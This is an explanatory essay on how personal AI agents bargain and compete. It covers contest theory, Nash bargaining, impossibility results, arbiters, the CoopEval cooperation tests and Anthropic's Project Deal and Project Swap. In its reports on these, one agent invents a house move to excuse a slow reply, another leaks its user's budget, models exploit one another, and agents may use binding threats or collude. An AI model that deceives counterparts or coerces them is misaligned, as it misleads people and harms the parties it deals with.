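Agents that run on the same model may have another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If Ben's agent reasons just as Ana's does, it will probably make the same choice, so Ana's agent should send a plain application and expect Ben's to do the same. Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument is sound, because Ana's agent doesn't cause Ben's to do anything, and Ana would do better with extras whatever Ben's agent chose. The argument is also less useful if Ben's agent comes from a rival company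 and works differently.

### How a race uses up the prize

In a real race, agents can choose how much to spend. Economists often use a model by Gordon Tullock, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out in general form. Let the flat be worth 100 to both Ana and Ben, in the same units as the money and effort their agents spend on getting it. The agents spend this whether they win or lose, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. If Ana's agent spends *x* and Ben's spends *y*, her average gain is:

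100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

If both spend 10, each user gains 50 − 10 = 40 on average. But Ana's agent could then spend 20, which would raise her chance to two thirds and her average gain to about 47. Ben's agent has the same reason to spend more. Each should stop when another unit of spending adds no more than it costs. For Ana, a small increase in *x* raises the value of her chance at a rate of 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², while the cost rises at a rate of 1, so she should stop when:

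100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

Ana and Ben are in the same position, so we can set *y* equal to *x*. The equation becomes 100*x*/(4*x*²) = 1, which gives *x* = 25. Both agents spend 25, and Ana and Ben still have even chances of getting the flat. Together the agents have spent half the flat's value, so each person gains 25 on average, whereas a coin toss would have given each of them 50 on average.

With *n* agents, the other *n* − 1 together spend (*n* − 1)*x*. The condition becomes 100(*n* − 1)*x*/(*nx*)² = 1, so each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*².

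| Agents | Each spends | All together spend | Average gain for each user | Average gain in a free lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

As more agents compete for the flat, each spends less, so no single agent's spending looks extravagant, but ten agents together waste a total equal to 90 per cent of the flat's value.

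The waste can be smaller. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that two unequal contestants spend less than two equal ones. If each unit Ana's agent spends is as effective as three of Ben's, their total falls from 50 to 37.5, though Ana now wins three times in four. This effect fades in contests with many contestants of each kind. Diminishing returns also reduce the waste. If an agent had to spend four times as much to double its impact, two equal agents would spend only 25 in total. People who care less may also stay out. If Ana and Ben both valued the flat at 100, the formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) implies that anyone who valued it at less than 50 should spend nothing.

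The waste can also be larger. If the landlord always chose the strongest application, however small the margin, even two agents would on average waste the whole 100. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes this result for auctions in which every bidder pays their bid and the highest bid wins.

Only some spending is wasted. If Ana offers a higher rent, the landlord gains what she loses. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce something useful, such as research, from those that only decide who gets the prize. An applicant who learns Portuguese for a job in Lisbon keeps the skill even if someone else is hired, but a second professional video of Ben does little for anyone.

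The exact figures may be unreliable. Cornes and Hartley mention Tullock's observation that people often seem to spend far less on real contests than the prize is worth. But in laboratory contests, people tend to spend more than the model predicts.

### Cheap and tireless contestants

In the model, this waste doesn't shrink when agents make it easier to apply. In Corchón's formula, the amount of effort is inversely proportional to the cost of each unit. If agents cut the cost of a follow-up message to a hundredth, each side sends a hundred times as many, so Ana and Ben together still spend 50. The landlord then has a hundred times as many messages to read, and the model doesn't count the landlord's time.

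Cheap agents also bring more people into the race. Ben was asleep when the flat appeared, so without an agent he might not have seen it until somebody else had taken it. Cornes and Hartley find that in contests people must pay to enter, contestants use up almost the whole value of the prize as the cost of entry falls towards zero. A race between the two people who were awake could become a race between ten people's agents, which in the table raises the waste from 50 to 90.

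A person checking a clinic's website for a cancelled appointment has to stop to sleep or go to work, but an agent can check every few seconds all week. Ana gets her appointment sooner if she is the only patient with an agent. Once every patient has one, the agents compete for the same number of appointments and the clinic's website gets much more traffic.

In the model, more effort always improves an applicant's chances. But if the clinic accepted one request from each patient and drew lots, an agent could do nothing useful after the first request, and making requests easier would save patients effort. Competition for flats, jobs and appointments is most likely to get worse where the fastest or most persistent applicant wins.

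The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes an early example in which Meta's agent, Muse, found the columnist a similar but cheaper plan from the same internet provider. Muse offered to phone the company and "ask for the retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. The column warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. Retailers in the United States already use AI to estimate which customers will stay at a given price.

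A discount for one customer is mostly a transfer from the company. But if every customer's agent phones every month to ask for one, the company may stop offering discounts or use its own agents to answer the calls. Both sides would then pay for conversations that change very little. This is a plausible extension of one anecdote, and the column does not measure how far this escalation has gone.

### Would better agents find a compromise?

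People often fight because they are tired, proud or badly informed, so we might hope that better agents would find the compromise their users missed. Dafoe and colleagues give some reason for this hope. They cite a classification of 144 games, each with two players who have two choices, that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the players a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. They think pure conflict is relatively rare in real life too.

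But a count of possible games doesn't measure how often people face each one, and the common interest may be small. Ana and Ben both want to avoid spending 25 on a race, but they still disagree about who should get the flat.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents could compromise in a simulated power grid. The agents served two control programs rather than two people. One program aimed to lower costs by running diesel generators and discharging the batteries while electricity was expensive. The other aimed to keep reserves for emergencies by saving the diesel and charging the batteries. The batteries mattered more to the first agent's objective than the generators did, so it could give up the generators. In one trial, the two agents negotiated directly and agreed within five rounds to burn no diesel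 and discharge the batteries slightly.

In another trial, the agents had to follow a fixed procedure that repeatedly proposed a weighted average of their positions. The reserve agent made smaller and smaller concessions and wouldn't move from charging to discharging, so the agents still hadn't agreed after ten rounds. Across 20 trials, the final settings were similar on average whether the agents negotiated directly, used a mediator or followed the procedure. But a battery can't charge and discharge at once, so at least one agent had to give way on that point.

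Ana's and Ben's agents might find a similar trade. Perhaps Ben mainly wants to be near his son's school, and Ana's agent knows of another flat near it. Or Ana might value the flat enough to pay Ben to withdraw, although they would still have to agree on how much. They could also toss a coin instead of racing, but only if each could trust the other to keep to the result and no third agent was still competing. If a third agent kept spending after theirs stopped, it would almost certainly get the flat.

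More capable agents may therefore remove some kinds of conflict and worsen others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other. They think AI could also help with conflict by searching through more possible solutions, checking that people keep agreements, or mediating. But they warn that the outcomes of conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents still have selfish incentives and become better at acting on them.

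Agents cannot find a compromise where no mutual gain exists. If Ana and Ben each want this particular flat and neither would give it up for money, a cleverer agent can only discover the deadlock sooner. The same is true if both want first place in the chess club, or if Ben wants Ana never to eat meat in her own kitchen and she wants to. Ben's agent might persuade him to stop minding, but that would change his wish instead of fulfilling it, and Carroll and colleagues found such influence hard to police. The agents could still save everybody time and money by agreeing to a coin toss to decide who gets the flat, but the loser would have to keep looking.

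## How can two agents reach an agreement, and when must they fail?

Ana and Ben can't both live in the quiet flat, but in many other dealings an agreement would help both of them. Suppose Ben is selling a desk. He would accept €60 or more and Ana would pay up to €100, so both gain from any price in between. Their agents still have to settle on one price, and if each holds out for a better one, the sale may not happen.

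### Dividing the gain

Each side's *disagreement point* is what it gets if there is no agreement. Here, Ben keeps a desk worth €60 to him, and Ana, who values the desk at €100, keeps her money. A side's *surplus* is how much more it gets from an agreement than from its disagreement point. At a price of €75, Ben's surplus is €15 and Ana's is €25. The two add up to €40 at any price, so each euro off the price moves one euro of surplus from Ben to Ana.

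In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for such cases, which is to choose the agreement that makes the product of the two surpluses as large as possible. For a price *p*, the product is:

(*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*)

The product is 15 × 25 = 375 at €75 and 30 × 10 = 300 at €90. It reaches its maximum of 20 × 20 = 400 at €80, so the agents should agree on that price.

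Nash didn't simply assume that the product was the right thing to maximise. He set out four conditions for a reasonable agreement and proved that only this rule meets them all:

- No other possible agreement is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- The units of utility don't matter, so the agreement stays the same if Ana's agent doubles all her numbers.
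- If an option that the agents would not have chosen disappears, their choice stays the same.

The third condition suits personal agents, because an agent that learns from Ana's choices can't put her utilities on the same scale as Ben's. But the condition also prevents the rule from favouring the person who cares more.

An alternative does help Ana. Suppose Carla offers her a similar desk at a price that would leave Ana with a gain of 20. Ana's disagreement point rises from 0 to 20, so her surplus from buying Ben's desk falls to 80 − *p*. The product (*p* − 60) × (80 − *p*) is largest at €70, so Carla's offer saves Ana €10 even though she never takes it.

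Needing the desk more has the opposite effect. If Ana's old desk collapses and she would now pay up to €140, the price without Carla's offer rises to €100. Caution can also reduce a person's share. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide €100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Ben values every euro equally. Ana is short of money, so the first euros matter most to her. Her utility for *y* euros is √*y*. The product of their utilities, (100 − *y*) × √*y*, is largest when *y* is about 33, so the rule gives her only a third of the money because she has more to fear from ending up with nothing. An agent may therefore do more for its user by finding a second seller than by negotiating well with the first.

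Ordinary haggling can lead to a similar result. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two sides who take turns to make offers while the total surplus shrinks. Suppose each refusal reduces it to a fraction *d* of what it was. If the first side proposes to keep a share *x*, the other should accept only if the remaining 1 − *x* is at least as good as refusing and making the same proposal a round later, which is worth *d* × *x*. Setting the two equal gives:

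*x* = 1/(1 + *d*)

If each refusal halves the surplus, the side that makes the first offer gets two thirds of it. If each refusal removes only 1 per cent, that side gets 50.3 per cent. Agents that can exchange offers in seconds lose very little by waiting, so two equally patient agents would end up close to an even split. If one side is less patient, it gets less. For example, if a deal loses a fifth of its value to Ana with each round of waiting, and a tenth of its value to Ben, Ana gets only about 36 per cent even when she makes the first offer.

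In this kind of haggling, Carla's desk might not lower the price at all. Ana already gains 20 from buying Ben's desk at €80, so she has no reason to leave for the same gain elsewhere, and Ben's agent knows this. If Ana has to walk away to get an alternative, it helps her only if it beats the deal she would otherwise reach. In Nash's calculation, Carla's desk has its full effect on the price because it is what Ana gets if the talks break down.

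### Two ideas of fairness

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops Nash's fourth condition. Suppose Ana and Ben share 100 credits for computer time, which they lose if they don't agree on a split. Ana could use all of them, but Ben could use at most 40. Nash's rule would split the credits evenly if Ben could use 50, but since he can't, it gives Ana 60 and Ben 40.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have got. Ana's maximum is 100 and Ben's is 40, so if the fraction is *k*:

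100*k* + 40*k* = 100

This makes *k* about 0.71. Ana gets about 71 credits and Ben about 29.

Ben could reasonably object to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If he could use up to 50 credits, an even split would waste none, but the rule would still give Ana 67 and him 33, because she could use more than 50 and he could not.

The argument against Nash's rule is that it can leave people worse off when their options improve. Suppose the agents can choose between three plans, or draw lots between them. One plan is worth 100 to Ana and nothing to Ben, another is worth nothing to her and 100 to him, and a compromise is worth 75 to each. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both choose the compromise. Now suppose a plan worth 100 to Ana and 70 to Ben replaces the compromise. Whatever utility Ana gets, the agents can now give Ben at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule picks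 the new plan, which lowers Ben's utility from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses a lottery between the new plan and Ben's favourite, with odds that give each of them about 77 on average.

Neither rule is obviously unfair, so Ana's agent could use one and Ben's the other. Ana's agent would then ask for 71 credits and Ben's for 40, a total of 111. They could end with nothing even though each asked only for what was fair under its own rule. If they tried to choose a rule first, they would have to bargain over that. Copying people wouldn't settle the choice either, because people in laboratory experiments have not consistently followed any of these rules, and some look for an easy solution that benefits both sides.

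### Why people miss deals that would help both

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement that two states would both prefer to a costly and risky fight, and asks why they sometimes fight anyway. The same puzzle applies to lawsuits. Suppose Ana's last landlord has kept her €1,000 deposit, each of them has an even chance of winning in court, and going to court would cost each of them €100. On average, Ana would gain €500 − €100 = €400 from a trial, and the landlord would lose €500 + €100 = €600. Both would do better if the landlord paid Ana any amount between €400 and €600 to settle.

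One reason is that each side may know something the other doesn't. Suppose Ana has photographs that raise her chance of winning to 80 per cent. A trial is now worth €700 to her, but the landlord still thinks the chances are even and won't pay more than €600. If he knew about the photographs, he would pay up to €900. Ana can solve this by showing him the photographs. It is harder to prove that she is prepared to fight for years, because someone who planned to give up next week would make the same claim. This is why Fearon's explanation combines private information with an incentive to misrepresent it.

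Agreements also fail when one side can't rely on the other's promise. Suppose Ana offers to pay Ben €500 after she moves into the quiet flat if he withdraws his application for it. Both might prefer this to a race. But once Ana has the keys, she gains nothing by paying, and an agent that cares only about her interests would look for a way to avoid it. Ben's agent can foresee this and refuse. If Ben asks for the money first, Ana has to worry that he will keep it and not withdraw. The more single-mindedly an agent serves its user, the less others can rely on its promises, unless something outside the agent enforces them.

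A third possible reason is that the thing in dispute can't be divided, like the flat. According to the LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Fearon found this less convincing, because most disputes involve several issues and the two sides can always draw lots. A coin toss would give each side an even chance of getting the flat. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment. On his view, what prevents an agreement is that whoever loses the toss can still apply, not the flat itself.

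### What secrecy costs

Ana's agent can't tell Ben's that she would pay €100, because Ben's agent would then ask for €99. Suppose both agents send a sealed price to a computer. If Ana's price is at least as high as Ben's, the computer sells her the desk at the average of the two. If both agents are honest, the price is €80. But if Ana's agent enters €80 instead of €100, she pays only €70. Ben's agent can also gain by entering a price above his real minimum, and if both agents exaggerate too much, there is no sale.

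No cleverer procedure can remove this problem entirely, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller with a single object. Each knows what it is worth to them, but can only assign probabilities to what it is worth to the other. The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither knows in advance whether a sale makes sense. In that situation, no procedure can have all of these properties:

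- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misstating its value if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The theorem covers every kind of negotiation, however long or sophisticated. Imagine a computer that asks each side for its value, works out how each would have negotiated, and carries out the result. If Ana could gain by lying to this computer, she could have gained in the original negotiation by behaving as if she had a different value. So if both sides were already negotiating as well as they could, neither would gain by lying to the computer. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to prove that no computer to which both sides would tell the truth could have the other three properties. The theorem also applies to more intelligent agents, because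 the failures come from what each side knows and wants.

The size of the loss depends on the probabilities. Suppose Ana's value and Ben's value are each equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100. Then the best possible procedure sells the desk only when Ana values it at least €25 more than Ben does. The sealed-price procedure achieves this if both agents shade their prices in a particular way, which is also the best reply to each other:

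- Ana's agent enters two thirds of her value plus €8.33.
- Ben's agent enters two thirds of his value plus €25.

If the desk is worth €100 to Ana and €60 to Ben, her agent bids €75, his asks €65, and the desk sells for €70. If the desk is worth only €80 to Ana, her agent bids €61.67, which is below the €65 Ben's agent asks. The sale fails, although both would have gained from any price between €60 and €80.

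*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the average gains for this case. A perfect procedure would produce an average gain of €16.67 per pair of traders, and the best possible one produces €14.06, about 84 per cent as much. The buyer would value the desk more than the seller in about 50 of 100 random pairs, but only about 28 pairs would complete a sale. The share of deals lost is much larger than the share of gains lost because the lost deals are the less valuable ones.

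A fixed price does nearly as well. If the desk's price is fixed at €50 and it sells only when both sides accept, neither side can benefit by lying, and they achieve 75 per cent of the possible gain. Kang and Vondrák prove that if both values come from the same distribution, the best fixed price is the average value, and it achieves at least half of the possible gain. Each agent only has to accept or reject the price, which reveals little else about its user.

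An outsider could also pay the two sides enough to make honesty worthwhile. In this example, that would take at least €16.67 per pair, as much as the whole gain from perfect trading.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone already knows that Ana values the desk more than Ben does, and it may not hold if only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A larger market also helps. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) explain in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* that traders misrepresent what they want in order to influence the price, and a single trader among hundreds has little influence on it. Ana's agent may therefore do better when there are many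 desks for sale than in a dispute with one neighbour.

### Proofs, pledges and arbiters

People usually can't prove what they are willing to pay, but an AI agent might be able to prove what its instructions are, for example by letting the other agent inspect them or having a trusted computer certify them. If both agents did this at the same time, and the instructions were accurate, they could agree on €80 immediately. Ana's agent could also prove that it would keep a promise.

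But an agent that shows its instructions first gives away its user's limit. Refusing to show them can also reveal information about the limit. A buyer whose limit was €65 would be glad to prove it, so if Ana's agent refused, Ben's could infer that her limit was higher. A proof also covers only what Ana told her agent. If she falsely told it that her limit was €70, the agent could honestly prove that it had been given that number. Even if she told the truth, an agent trained to get her good prices could learn to understate what she wants.

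Agents might also bind themselves to an agreement. Ana's agent could place the €500 for Ben in an account that pays him automatically when he withdraws his application, so neither would have to trust the other.

The same ability makes threats more effective. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats matter. Suppose Ben's agent binds itself to flood Ana with complaints if she doesn't buy the desk. This would lower her utility by 20 and cost Ben 5 in effort. Ben's disagreement point falls by 5 and Ana's by 20, so the product becomes:

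(*p* − 55) × (120 − *p*)

It is largest at €87.50, so the threat raises the price by €7.50 even if Ben's agent never carries it out. If agents can make binding threats, each has a reason to look for ways to hurt the other's user that do little harm to its own. An agent could remove that reason by refusing to bargain under threat, but only if the other agent knew about the refusal in advance and believed it.

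Agents can also bind themselves to a price. If Ana's agent commits to paying no more than €61 and can prove it, Ben is better off accepting €61 than keeping the desk. But if Ben's agent has already committed to taking no less than €99, there is no sale. This is another game of chicken. Whichever agent commits first has the advantage, so each has a reason to commit before it knows what the other user wants.

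A third possibility is for both agents to report to a neutral arbiter. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which fixed code sets the price, and language models can search and talk but can't choose the numbers. In its example, a customer with a private limit of $1,000 wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz. A seller lists a package at $1,050 but would accept $910. The arbiter takes the lower of the customer's limit and the list price, checks that this is above the seller's minimum, and applies Nash's rule to get ($1,000 + $910)/2 = $955. The customer must approve the offer before the system holds any money. If the customer's limit were $900, there would be no agreement.

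An arbiter of this kind keeps each side's limit from the other during the talks, and flattery and persistence don't affect it. Cognizant also expects it to stop language models from making concessions out of excessive kindness. But the company acknowledges that it doesn't make anyone honest. The customer could have lowered the price from $955 to $930 by entering a limit of $950 instead of the true $1,000. The price can also reveal the other side's limit. A seller who knows the rule can double $955 and subtract its own minimum of $910 to find the customer's limit of $1,000, which would be useful in their next negotiation.

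The demonstration also considers only price, and ignores things such as cancellation terms and the quality of the room. Agents have more to misstate when wishes cover more than price. In the computer-credits example, Ben gets 29 credits under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if he is honest. If he claims he could use all 100, he gets 50, which covers the 40 he can really use. Under Nash's rule he gets 40 by telling the truth, so he has no reason to lie. An arbiter's rule therefore affects how honest agents will be, as well as how much each gets when they are honest.

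Both sides must also trust the arbiter. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker between the two traders could set the terms to maximise its own profit. Cognizant thinks independent companies would have to provide arbiters, and warns that trade could come to depend on an arbiter and stop if it failed.

### A test of four remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several *mechanisms* for getting selfish agents to cooperate. Each changes the situation rather than the agents. We can see how they work in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where Ana and Ben each get 5 if both applications are plain and 2 if both have paid extras. If only one of them adds extras, that user gets 7 and the other gets 0.

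**Repetition** can make cooperation worthwhile if the same agents meet again and remember what happened. If Ana's agent adds extras today, she gains 2 now, but she loses 3 in every later round if Ben's agent never trusts hers again. She does better by cooperating if, after each round, the chance of another is above 40 per cent.

**Reputation.** Each agent meets a new partner every time but can see how that partner behaved towards others.

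**Mediation.** Each agent can hand its decision to a mediator with a published plan. For example, the mediator might send plain applications for both people if both agents delegate, but add extras to the application if only one does. Ana's agent can then delegate without the risk that Ben's agent will take advantage of it.

In a **contract**, the agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose an agent that adds extras has to pay the other side 3. If Ben's application is plain, Ana now gets 5 with a plain application and 4 with extras. If Ben's has extras, she gets 3 with a plain application and 2 with extras. A plain application is therefore better for Ana in both cases.

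Tewolde and colleagues tested these mechanisms in four games with similar conflicts. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models against one another in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, the models wrote their own proposals and voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0 is what players get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everybody does. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common.

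| Mechanism | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without repeated interaction, mediation or contracts, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always refused to cooperate. GPT-4o earned less as a result, so it died out when the models competed, leaving even less cooperation. With any of these mechanisms, competition favoured cooperation instead.

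Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between rational players, if repetition and reputation are likely enough to continue and the reputation records are detailed enough. So the differences in the table come from how well the models used the mechanisms. They rarely handled reputation well, and even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, because a contract states what each action will cost, whereas a record of past behaviour has to be interpreted. He cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with a clear shared norm might do better. Personal agents will often deal with strangers they never meet again.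 They can't rely on repetition in those cases, so it matters how well the other three mechanisms work.

The games were also easier than Ana's and Ben's dealings because every model was given the value of each outcome to every player, so no one had a private limit to hide. The results show that contracts and mediators can help agents keep an agreement, but the experiments didn't test whether agents would report their users' wishes honestly. The scores also exclude effects on people outside the game, such as the landlord. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

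Tewolde also reports a follow-up study of whether models cooperate more with partners that make similar decisions, an idea that resembles Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with a copy of yourself. The models generally cooperated more when they received a high similarity score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. A dishonest counterpart could easily exploit an agent that behaved this way by claiming to be like it.

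Even successful contracts did not benefit everyone equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Gemini earned more than it would have if everybody had cooperated, which is possible because contracts move points from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games, though it usually did better once the models that exploited it had become rarer. An overly generous personal agent may commit its user to a contract before that happens.

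## What happened when agents traded and negotiated for people?

Tewolde and colleagues told their models what every outcome was worth to every player. A personal agent has to learn what its user wants before it can negotiate, and it usually has to guess what the other side wants. Several experiments since 2025 have tested agents in situations closer to this, and two of them used people's real belongings.

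### A market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude models buy and sell things for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might like to buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. Anthropic paid this afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had earned or spent.

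The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program called on them in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading started, nobody could step in and the agents could not check anything with their users. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants did not find out which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

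In that market the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so the average participant bought or sold something about five times. The agents had to find one another among more than 500 listings and haggle in ordinary language. Some of them behaved oddly. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent did so, but it also told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, which few human buyers would have revealed. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a house move to explain its slow reply.

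Most participants were satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such an agent. But they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agent, so other people would probably be harder to please.

### What a weaker model costs its user

Participants had the same belongings and instructions in every market, so Anthropic could compare how the same person or item did with each model. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

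| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The two price differences are 13 and 12 per cent of the average price across all four markets, which was about $20. Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and several buyers bid the price up to $65, whereas Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and a buyer bargained the price down to $35. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller, and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku did.

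Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high, because only completed deals have a price and Opus may have found better opportunities. That matters for measuring negotiating skill, but a seller would probably care little whether the extra money came from a tougher negotiator or a keener buyer. The buyer kept the $27 that Haiku failed to get for the bicycle, so a higher price would only have moved money from buyer to seller, whereas an extra deal normally leaves both better off.

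People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 favouring neither. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. These similar averages may hide a difference, because if the ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, a weak agent that sold for too little and paid too much would get ratings on opposite sides of 4, which could cancel out.

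The survey also asked participants to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. Anthropic found no good evidence that people noticed their disadvantage, but it didn't show that they couldn't.

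*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) offers the explanation that participants could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This is true in ordinary life. If Ana's agent sells her bicycle for $38 and she would have accepted $30, she will be pleased, and she'll never learn that it could have sold for $65. The explanation fits the experiment less well, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before they ranked them. Perhaps they cared more about which things they took home than about a few dollars on each. If so, they weren't making a mistake, but asking people how happy they are with their agents would be a poor way to detect overcharging.

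### Good trading on poor information

One participant's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but did not know he had that snowboard. A single question would have prevented the purchase, but the market's rules did not allow the agent to ask him.

In a follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much this kind of ignorance worsens outcomes for users. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten of the books themselves, so the researchers could check how accurately each agent had judged its user's tastes.

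The agent's ranking agreed with the user's on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, since the agent had to infer the user's opinions of ten particular books from a chat about reading habits. But for about two pairs in five, the agent would have tried to get the book its user liked less.

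Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what they did not know about their users. A simple calculation shows why knowledge can matter so much more. Suppose there are two books on offer and Ana's agent picks the one she prefers with probability 0.61. It then gets the book it is after with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends up with the other one. Ana gets the book she prefers either when the agent is right and succeeds, or when it is wrong and fails:

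0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.1 ≈ 0.59

Perfect trading skill would raise this only to 0.61, while learning exactly what Ana likes, with no change in trading skill, would raise it to 0.9. The 0.9 for trading is invented, but for any agent that usually gets what it goes after, most of the remaining gain comes from knowing better what the person wants.

An agent that trades better can even leave its user worse off. If the agent were usually wrong about which book Ana wanted, getting better at haggling would lower her chance of getting it.

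Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. Half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to try to make sure that everybody left with a book. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, which puts the number of participants at 201, reports that the considerate agents scored only 0.02 points less than the ruthless ones, although they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Agents using Opus scored 0.12 points more than agents using Haiku.

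According to Clubic, these scores rest on Claude's ranking of the books. So they measure how well an agent got what it predicted its user wanted. If an agent is no more accurate about the books it swaps than about other pairs, its user would agree that a swap was an improvement only 61 per cent of the time, and some of Opus's advantage would not benefit its user. Considerate agents probably also gave up some books that their users didn't much want. An agent can give up such books with little loss to its user, if it can identify them.

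### Do instructions matter?

Instructions also seemed to make little difference in Project Deal. One participant wanted an agent that would be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive tactics. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and most of the $6 difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid $0.56 more on average than other buyers.

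These estimates are very imprecise. The statistics behind the buyers' $0.56 imply a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so aggressive buyers may have saved as much as buyers with the better model did. Participants also chose their own instructions, and people who like to bargain hard may own or want different things from people who don't. Anthropic notes that its result seems at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions affect how their agents perform.

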